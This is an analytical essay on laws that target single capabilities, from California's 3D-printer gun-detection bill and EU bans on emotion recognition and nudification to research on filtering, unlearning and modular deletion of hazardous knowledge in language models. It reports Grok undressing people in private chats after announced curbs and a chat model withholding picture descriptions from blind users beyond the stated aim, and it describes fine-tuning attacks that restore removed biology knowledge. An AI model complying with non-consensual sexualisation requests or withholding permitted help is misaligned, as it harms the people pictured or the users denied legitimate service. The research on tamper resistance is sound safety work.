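In June, the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) cited information that ASTM would publish its standard a few months before September 2028. If it does, and the state takes the full two years, the sales ban would begin in the second half of 2031. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, thinks reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the ban will never begin. That may be too confident, because the law does not require perfect detection and ASTM could publish a standard that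 tolerates a fair number of errors.

Udinmwen reports in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026) that existing printers are exempt. Owners can certainly keep using them, but it is less clear that selling one after the ban starts is legal, because the enacted text drops the June version's exception for private resale.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

Printing normally takes several steps. A designer makes a 3D model, a program called a slicer divides it into layers and turns them into movement instructions, and the printer's built-in software, its firmware, carries these out. The June version of AB 2047 described two places for the check:

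- **In the firmware.** The printer examines the movement instructions before it starts. This works with any slicer, but the firmware has to work out the object's shape from a long list of movements, and most printers have small processors.
- **In the slicer.** The program examines the original model, which is easier to analyse. The printer must then reject instructions from every other slicer, or users could simply switch programs.

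In either design, the algorithm would compare files with a library of known gun designs and look for modified versions. Someone has to keep adding new gun designs to the library. Sharing such files can lead to a lawsuit in California, so AB 2047 protects people who share them solely to build or test blocking technology.

Gun parts are harder to recognise than banknotes. A central bank can add a machine-readable mark to its notes, and a counterfeiter who removes the mark makes a worse copy. Gun designers have no reason to add a mark, so a detection algorithm has to judge an object by its shape, and many harmless objects have similar shapes. Stevenson gives the example of a model of a hand drill. If the algorithm allows it, a gun designer can try to make a weapon that looks like a drill.

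Even a low error rate could block many lawful print jobs, because gun parts are probably a tiny share of what people print. Suppose 10 jobs in a million are gun parts, and the algorithm catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly blocking one harmless job in a thousand. It would block 9 or 10 gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects. For wrongful blocks to be as few as correct ones, the error rate on harmless files would have to be about one in 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a standard has to limit wrongful blocks as well as missed gun parts.

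### Objections to the printer bills and the sponsors' replies

A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the California Senate Public Safety Committee that detection would flag simple shapes, toys and film props as gun parts, and that users could get real gun parts past it by altering the design or finishing the object by hand. The coalition also argued that printers lack the processing power to do the comparison themselves, so manufacturers would have to send every print job to their servers. Such a system would let a company see whatever its customers print, and a government could later extend the list of banned objects.

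The bill's supporters reply that it does not need perfect detection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) shows that the June version barred the state from requiring a perfect success rate at detecting guns or preventing evasion. *California Assembly Passes Landmark Bill* (2026), by Moms Demand Action, another sponsor of the bill, describes the blocking technology as already existing. Yet the Public Safety Committee's staff could not find any performance standard for it. Both can be true, since companies may sell detection software that nobody has tested against an agreed measure.

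Many hobbyists repair or improve their printers by installing open-source firmware, which anyone may read and change, and doing so could remove the blocking. According to Tom's Hardware, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that making it a crime to disable the blocking would effectively outlaw such firmware. Committee staff thought that unlikely, because the crime required an intent to make guns. The June version also allowed designs compatible with open-source software if they resisted evasion as effectively as other designs.

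The legislature removed that crime from the bill in July, but makers may still have a reason to lock their printers. If the state's standard requires resistance to evasion, makers can comply most easily by building printers that accept only their own firmware and slicer. A company that already wants to keep customers within its own software would have a legal excuse to do so.

Supporters also argue that the threat is growing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, cites a report by Everytown that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The report used data from twenty cities, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026). California's count of all untraceable guns, including those assembled from kits, fell by 23 per cent between 2021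 and 2023. Printed guns can increase while the total falls, especially if tighter rules on kits lead some people to print guns instead.

### Comparing the two requirements

A requirement to resist modification mostly burdens the maker, which must redesign and test the product before selling it. People who repair or experiment with products lose some freedom, but someone who uses a radio scanner to follow aircraft hardly notices the sealed circuits. A requirement to refuse a task affects lawful users every time they print or copy something. It also continues after the sale, because someone has to keep updating the library of prohibited designs, and a printer may outlast the company that made it.

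Engineers can measure a scanner's signal rejection on a bench and get the same result each time. Whether someone can "readily" alter a product is harder to test because it depends on the person's skill, their tools, and whether anyone has published instructions. Testing whether a product refuses the right tasks requires a set of prohibited and harmless files. If makers know the files in advance, they can tune the algorithm to pass, and a good score is weak evidence of how it will handle designs that appear the following year.

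A determined user can get around either requirement. Someone could buy an older scanner, and a person who wants to print a gun could use an older printer, build one from common components or use a computer-controlled milling machine instead. The law can still be useful if most of the people it targets would not go to that trouble. This is plausible for someone who photocopies a banknote on impulse, but less so for someone making a gun, who has already found a design and is prepared to print and assemble it. Some gun makers may still lack the skill to get around a block. Police arrested a San Jose teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. A printer that blocked the files might have stopped him, or he might have looked for different firmware.

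## AI products changed by rules on a single capability

A 3D printer that blocks gun parts has to distinguish them from other shapes. AI developers face a harder version of this problem because one model can often perform both the restricted task and similar lawful ones. Software that detects anger in a customer's voice can also detect it in an employee's, and an image editor that can change someone's clothes can usually remove them. Companies have mostly responded by limiting who can use a function and where, or by describing it differently. They have seldom documented a change in what the model itself can do.

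### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban applies only when all of its elements are present. A shop may therefore use AI to analyse its customers' moods, but not those of its cashiers.

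Although the article containing the ban does not mention faces or voices, the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, because the act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses such data. The act's preamble supports this reading by justifying the ban partly on the weak science of reading feelings from outward signs, which vary between cultures and situations. This ban does not stop an employer from inferring an employee's mood from the words of an email, because they are not biometric data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* accordingly lists inference from written text among the examples outside the ban. Typing patterns do count as biometric data, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, so an employer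 may not use them to infer mood.

This leaves text analysis as a substitute. Language models are good at reading messages, and a manager could learn more about which employees are unhappy from their messages than from their faces. On the Commission's reasoning, a vendor might also transcribe an employee's calls and analyse only the transcript, although data-protection and employment law would still apply. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could read the article more broadly.

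The guidelines also distinguish emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an airline can monitor whether its pilots are tired. Software may report that someone is smiling but not infer that an employee is happy. A vendor could exploit that distinction by reporting the smile and leaving the manager to draw the conclusion.

A product may need little change to comply with a rule on a single capability. Call centres, for example, are allowed to track anger in customers' voices but not in their employees'. A recorded call contains both voices, but the vendor can keep the same model if it analyses only the customer's side.

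In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses, where feasible and proportionate, to exclude those uses in their customer contracts, and to give customers instructions on lawful use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also highlights the guidelines' advice on how to avoid supplying a prohibited system. But a model that accepts pictures or sound often cannot classify the person in them as an employee, a student or a customer. Contract terms are easier to write than a filter that makes this distinction, though they depend on customers obeying them.

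There is no well-documented case of a vendor removing emotion recognition because of the EU ban. Two well-known withdrawals came before the ban. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Microsoft said in June 2022 that it would retire the emotion feature of its face-analysis service, citing privacy and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. Other vendors may have changed contracts or disabled settings for European employers without announcing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the act does not prohibit all emotion recognition. Vendors therefore had good reason to keep the function for other customers.

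### What makes a nudification system illegal in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act that addresses "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

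A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, can break the rule in two ways. It can intend the system to make such material. Or it can supply a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. In short:

prohibited supply = prohibited purpose, or (foreseeable output and inadequate safeguards)

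A general-purpose model is therefore not illegal just because it can produce the material, and according to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, providers may develop that ability. A user breaks the rule only by trying to make the material, so someone who gets a nude picture by accident has not broken it, even if the provider should have prevented the picture from being made.

In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, a politician who helped negotiate the text, called the rule an "outright ban" on nudification apps. That description is fair for apps built to undress people without their consent, but for general image generators the rule is closer to a duty to take precautions.

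The recitals list precautions a provider could take, such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Only removing training material aims to keep the model from developing the ability. Under the recitals, measures are acceptable if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material, but the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. Recitals guide judges but cannot override an article, so a developer whose filter fails once in a thousand attempts cannot be sure it complies. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027.

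The ban does not cover much sexual or revealing material, including pictures of invented adults, cartoonish bodies, and realistic pictures of people in underwear that hides their intimate parts. It also allows medical simulations and software that shows customers how clothes would look on them. It permits changing the background of an existing nude picture because this does not expose anything more.

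A company may also offer a system that makes nude images of real people who consent, but the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. This is much harder than asking whoever uploads a photograph to tick a box.

### The nudifier sites and the open models behind them

Consent checkboxes were nevertheless the main visible response when the ban took effect. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Many offered menus of sexual acts and poses, and they generally relied on users to confirm that the person pictured had consented.

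To avoid undressing a real person, the investigation tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six displayed the result for free. The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the picture did not show an identifiable person. But to rely on that difference, a site would need a way to tell invented people from real ones, and the test found no sign that any site had one. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators test such services with real photographs that people donate for the purpose.

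At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download and run. Withdrawing one site does little to reduce the supply if another can install the same model. The EU therefore had to decide how far the original developer is responsible. Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) explains that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version as a new system. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by the German civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, had argued that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions should be protected from liability for other people's misuse.

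That division of responsibility is sensible, but it depends on authorities being able to find whoever made the change. It is also hard to apply when a user can remove a safeguard by deleting one setting, because the developer will have trouble arguing that this was a "significant technical modification".

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework.

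The Commission is also pressing the companies that lead customers to the apps. It asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Those companies have far more to lose from a fine than an anonymous website does. Their cooperation would make nudifiers harder to find without changing what the software can do.

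### How X and xAI restricted Grok

The best-documented product changes came almost a year before the EU ban, after a scandal that added to the pressure for it. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

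xAI first restricted access by payment. On 9 January 2026 Grok began telling users on X that they needed a subscription to generate or edit pictures, while the separate Grok app still generated them for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A payment record makes a user easier to trace, but subscribers could still misuse the tool. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend.

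*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes two further restrictions that X announced on 14 January. The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user in any country. X would also region-lock the generation of pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, blocking it "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* points out that the rules differed depending on whether someone tagged the Grok account in a post or opened the Grok tab.

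These limits went further in one respect than the later EU ban, which does not generally cover pictures of people in bikinis. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics analysed over 20,000 Grok images and found that more than half of the people in them wore "minimal attire", so many of the pictures that caused the scandal may not have shown the body parts the EU definition requires.

The restrictions worked poorly at first. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test, run after the announcement, in which nine reporters uploaded pictures of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. dev.ua's *Despite Musk's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people* reports that Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent, from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporter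 had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the pictures would be used to humiliate them.

The tests took place in private conversations, whereas X had announced limits on Grok's public output, so both the announcement and the test results could be accurate. A company that blocks a function in one place has not complied with a rule on the capability if users can reach the same model somewhere else.

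In March an Amsterdam court prohibited Grok from digitally undressing residents of the Netherlands who had not explicitly consented. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the order set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make the illegal material.

A region lock cannot satisfy an order like this, because it depends on the user's location and the court protected the person in the picture. Someone in Texas can upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht. Offlimits (2026), the Dutch organisation that brought the case, argues that Grok may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world because it does not check where victims live. That is the winning side's reading, but xAI probably could not reliably identify Dutch residents from photographs, and trying would require the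 kind of face recognition that other laws restrict.

In June Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Instructions for getting around the limits were also circulating publicly. The pictures may be old, so the Reuters test is stronger evidence that Grok was still making such images. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million.

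The Commission was still investigating X under a separate law on online platforms in December 2026. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three annual reports on the risks its service creates. She attributes the scandal to a company that removed safeguards or never built them, and doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not fully enforced its existing rules. However, the new ban makes supplying an inadequately protected system an offence even for a company too small to have to file such reports.

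### The Illinois law on AI therapy

The Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, this definition could cover many ordinary chatbot conversations. But the act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so how a product is described can affect whether it is legal.

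In Illinois, licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. They also may not use it to detect emotions or mental states. This ban is not limited to biometric data, so a therapist who had software search a client's messages for signs of depression would be taking a legal risk.

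Slingshot AI withdrew its therapy chatbot, Ash, from Illinois. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in the state who downloaded the app saw a message urging them to contact their legislators. The company complained that the law had banned products like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The complaint was self-interested but has some merit, since people in Illinois could still discuss depression with ChatGPT, whose maker does not sell it as a therapist.

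Earkick, another mental-health app, changed its website's description of the product from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care", according to the same report. The new wording does not change what the chatbot can do, and it may not be enough in Illinois, where both providing and advertising therapy without a licence are illegal. Other states had also passed laws on AI and mental health, so the Illinois act was probably one of several reasons for the change.

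Not every withdrawal in this period was a response to the law. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, shut down at the end of June 2025, before Illinois acted. Its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration.

Little is known about what happened to Ash's users in Illinois. Some may have found a human therapist, but others may have moved to a general chatbot not designed for people in distress. Whether the law protected them depends largely on how many did each.

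### Chat models that decline to name faces

Some developers have made their chatbots refuse to name people in photographs. No law specifically requires this, but consent laws on face data are a likely reason. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, let blind users of the app Be My Eyes test a version of GPT-4 that described pictures. In July 2023 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that the model could recognise some public figures, but that OpenAI had blocked this. She explained that the feature could cause legal trouble under the consent rules in Illinois and Europe.

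When OpenAI released the picture feature to ChatGPT users that September, it said that the model was not always accurate about people and that such systems should respect individuals' privacy. It did not name a statute in that announcement. The law is a plausible cause of the refusal, but OpenAI's explanation is weaker evidence of a legal cause than Ring's explanation of its region locks, which cited legislation.

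In the technical document accompanying the release, OpenAI reported testing the model on pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. The model refused to identify them more than 98 per cent of the time. In 2024, Anthropic published instructions telling its Claude models to respond as if they were "completely face blind". Claude could still describe a picture and discuss someone the user named.

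In both cases the company changed the model's answers, but the model may still have been able to recognise faces. A company can also delete an instruction like Anthropic's without retraining the model. It is unclear how much refusing to identify a face helps a developer in Illinois, where the scan itself requires consent. The developer would do better to argue that its model never makes such a scan, because it processes the whole picture and does not store a separate template of the face.

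The restriction particularly disadvantages blind people. Hill described Jonathan Mosen, a user in New Zealand who had enjoyed hearing what people looked like until the app began telling him that it had obscured faces for privacy reasons. OpenAI had withheld descriptions as well as names, which is over-compliance if its aim was to satisfy laws on identification. Someone determined to identify a stranger could still use a face search engine such as PimEyes.

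### China's draft controls on exporting models

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A programming interface lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The draft therefore restricts where the models run, but customers abroad could still use the same capabilities.

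If the ministry adopts this wording, the rule would probably favour hosted access from servers in China. This is an inference from the draft, and no developer is known to have changed how it delivers a model because of it. A developer that now installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would need a licence, but could avoid one by running the model in China and selling only its output. Hosting would also let the developer keep control of the model's parameters, which a customer could copy from an installed model.

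Hosted access would not suit banks or hospitals that are unwilling to send confidential data to China, or whose governments forbid it. Serving foreign customers from China would also use computing power that Chinese developers have trouble getting. SemiAnalysis expects a shift toward running finished models abroad. If the draft counts a developer's own foreign servers as overseas deployment, the developer would need Beijing's permission to run restricted models on them.

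The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for further open-source exports. A developer might therefore have a reason to publish a model before the final list takes effect, though ChinaTalk reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until then.

### What the changes removed

The documented responses differ in how much they took away:

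| Rule or concern | Documented change | What it removed | What stayed available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU emotion ban | None clearly due to the ban | Nothing known | Inference from text, and from customers' faces and voices |
| EU nudification ban | Consent checkboxes on nudifier sites | Nothing | Nude images from most of the largest sites |
| Earlier pressure over Grok | Paywall, editing block and region lock | A feature, in some places | Sexualised images in private chats, at least in January 2026 |
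| Illinois therapy law | Ash withdrew and Earkick changed its wording | One product in one state, and a description | General chatbots |
| Consent laws on face data | Chat models declined to name people | An answer | Descriptions of pictures, and separate face search engines |
| China's draft controls | None yet | Nothing | Access through websites and programming interfaces |

None of these companies has shown that it removed an ability from a model. Ash's withdrawal is the most complete change in the table, but the chatbot still works in other states. General-purpose developers have good reason to avoid removing abilities, because lawful products often depend on the same ones. An image model with no information about the human body would be less likely to violate the nudification ban, but it would be worse at drawing swimmers or illustrating a medical textbook.

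The rules also burden specialised products more heavily than general ones. Ash's developer could not easily deny that the product offered therapy, while the developer of a general chatbot that discusses the same problems has a much better argument that its product does not. The EU's emotion ban has a similar effect, since a company that sells mood monitoring to employers has an obvious prohibited purpose and the maker of a general model does not. The second part of the nudification ban largely avoids this imbalance by making general-purpose providers responsible for foreseeable output. But it requires regulators to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which is much harder than checking how the developer advertises the product.

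## Removing or blocking one capability in a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose AI model has no component that does only one job, so a developer can't leave out a capability the way a camera maker can leave out a microphone. This probably helps explain why companies have responded to single-capability laws more by changing who can use a function, or how they describe it, than by changing the model. To change the model, a developer can keep it from learning something, try to delete the knowledge afterwards, or leave the knowledge in place and block its use. Researchers have tested all three approaches since 2025, mostly on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They often use harmless subjects, such as medicine or a programming language, as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

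### Why there is no single part to leave out

A language model learns by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. The same parameters help with many subjects, and nobody assigns a group of them to chemistry or French. A model can also pick up an ability from text that is mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

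Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for the parameters behind particular facts and skills in several small models. None of their four search techniques reliably beat edits at untargeted or random places. They also tried to remove the ability to write Perl, a programming language, from an 8-billion-parameter model without harming its ability to write two others, Python and Bash. In three of five attempts that edited every layer, Bash deteriorated past their limit before Perl had declined enough. When they then trained the model to preserve Bash during the edit, the same thing happened in all five attempts.

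Researchers usually test whether an ability is gone or only hidden by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A hidden ability tends to return quickly, whereas a model that never had the ability should take much longer to learn it.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning about a subject by removing that subject from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strict filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier kept harmless documents that the strict filter would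 have removed from the last stage of training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, on 550 billion tokens each. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. On a test in which the model rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance at hazardous biology, and they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

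O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing biology. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The longest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone who could run it could run a longer one. They think the text needed for an attack would be harder to get than the computing power. The research collection they used, a fairly harmless proxy, and its tests together cost more than $200,000 to produce.

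Other researchers have since questioned what this slow relearning proves. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) ran new attacks on the same models. In one set-up, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent accuracy on the questions it was learning, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9 per cent. They could also make the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data. They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to make a model resist tampering. This conclusion may be too strong, because their attacks lasted only about 300 training steps. But the results do show that a developer cannot infer missing knowledge from slow relearning in one test, or the reverse.

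Document filters also discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Rathi and Radford reduced this waste by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as the subject to remove, so a page on cell biology could stay in the training set without its sentences about treating patients. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

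The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

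*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary steps, the training program took one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring these predictions back to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many tokens, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the text the model had trained on. The model also lost some knowledge of biology, though most of that loss came from the filter.

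Filtering training data seems to work best on whole fields of knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering has been less durable for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate the knowledge needed to attack computers from the knowledge needed to defend them. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI published for download, was ineffective.

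A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on hazardous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, makes the same point about models that can search the internet. A model with no knowledge of a field may be worse than an expert at finding and judging sources, as a person would be, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

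A developer also has to choose what to filter before training begins. If a legislature restricts a new capability a year later, the developer has to retrain the model or use another method. The filters developers currently use can be much coarser than those in the research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from one model's training data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

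### Confining knowledge to parts the developer can delete

If a model has no separate part for biology, a developer can try to create one. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of the parameters in every layer of a 254-million-parameter model, which they trained on English Wikipedia. Training on biology articles could change only those parameters. When the model trained on text clearly about other subjects, they switched the reserved parameters off, so the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

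Shilov's method kept more general knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge, but it slowed general training by about 6 per cent. It also coped better with labelling mistakes. If a filter misses an article on viruses, the whole model learns from it. With Shilov's method, the reserved parameters already specialise in biology, so they absorb much of what the model learns from an unlabelled biology article.

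In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four small modules to each layer of their models, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off when the model runs, so a single training run gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations. Filtering would need a separate training run for each combination.

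In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off gave results close to filtering, including after limited fine-tuning. Its advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. In that case, an 800-million-parameter model with the modules off predicted text on the missing subjects as well as an ordinary model given 60 per cent of the training, while a filtered model did as well as one given 85 per cent. Both figures are high partly because general knowledge of English helps a model predict text on any subject.

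These methods require the developer to plan ahead, as filtering does. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead started with finished mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's. Their method has four main steps:

1. They add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts whose use increases most when the text is hazardous instead of general.
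2. They continue training so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones.
3. They train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
4. They delete the new experts and use a light form of unlearning on what remains.

One of the models they tested was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. Deleting experts lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Putting them back raised the score to 80.8 per cent, so the developer could give the full model to approved researchers and the reduced one to the public.

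The model's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Across the three models in the study, biology and health questions made up 15 per cent of the test but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the decline. Less predictably, when the researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent, though further training restored most of the loss.

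Jin and colleagues report that their method was the only one whose effect lasted through ordinary fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of general instruction data, the hazardous-biology score of Qwen3.5 treated with their method rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent, while that of a version treated with a standard unlearning method rose from 44.1 to 78.3. But this comparison favours the new method, because the researchers fine-tuned their model with the removable experts attached and deleted them afterwards. Those experts absorbed much of the hazardous material, and someone who downloads the public version does not have them. The result is good evidence that a developer can keep improving its own model safely, but much weaker evidence about what happens when other people fine-tune the public version.

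### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a finished model. It appeals to developers because they can use it after a test or a new law identifies a problem. A common version, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal signals, while the signals for other text change little.

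*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", applies a strict definition, under which a model has unlearned some data only if it is practically indistinguishable from one that never trained on that data. The model must therefore also lose any useful abilities that came from that data. A method that preserves them may be valuable, but in the paper's terms it would be suppression or editing.

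Most current methods are forms of suppression in this sense. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 of them in image classifiers and, for the majority, could restore most of the supposedly deleted information. Proud and Fram found something similar in language models. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to withhold simple geographical facts, and both refused all 159 test questions. But when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions that included the right answer, the models picked it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the original model.

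The same researchers had more success removing Perl when they edited just one layer. All five attempts reduced the skill while keeping the drop in pass rate under the researchers' limit of 10 percentage points for both Python and Bash. But each of the five models recovered at least half of its lost Perl performance after fine-tuning on eight examples.

The researchers also found that saving a model at lower precision can undo some of the unlearning. Developers often train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it with 16-bit ones, and the rounding can erase small changes. In some early runs, the unlearning effect was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version being trained. A developer that tests only the training version could therefore publish a model that still has much of the skill.

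Two of the studies measured how much fine-tuning on the missing subject it took to bring a model back to the level of an ordinary one:

| Study and subject | Method | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| | Filtering | 85 to 92 million |
| | Confining and deleting | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Filtering | 0.10 million |
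| | Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million |
| | Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The figures for filtering alone differ by a factor of more than 800 because the studies used different models, subjects and training text. The figures are therefore useful for comparing methods within a study but not for setting a legal standard. In both studies, unlearning added much less protection than the best method applied during training.

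Changes made after training can keep a model from using hazardous information supplied in a prompt, which filtering the training data cannot do. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material. It kept models from answering questions on hazardous biology even when the prompt included the relevant passage. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

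### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer shows the model many prohibited requests paired with refusals and adjusts it until it declines similar requests. A developer can use this method to stop a chatbot from naming people in photographs. The model keeps the underlying ability, so it can perform as well as before on related lawful work, except when it wrongly refuses a lawful request.

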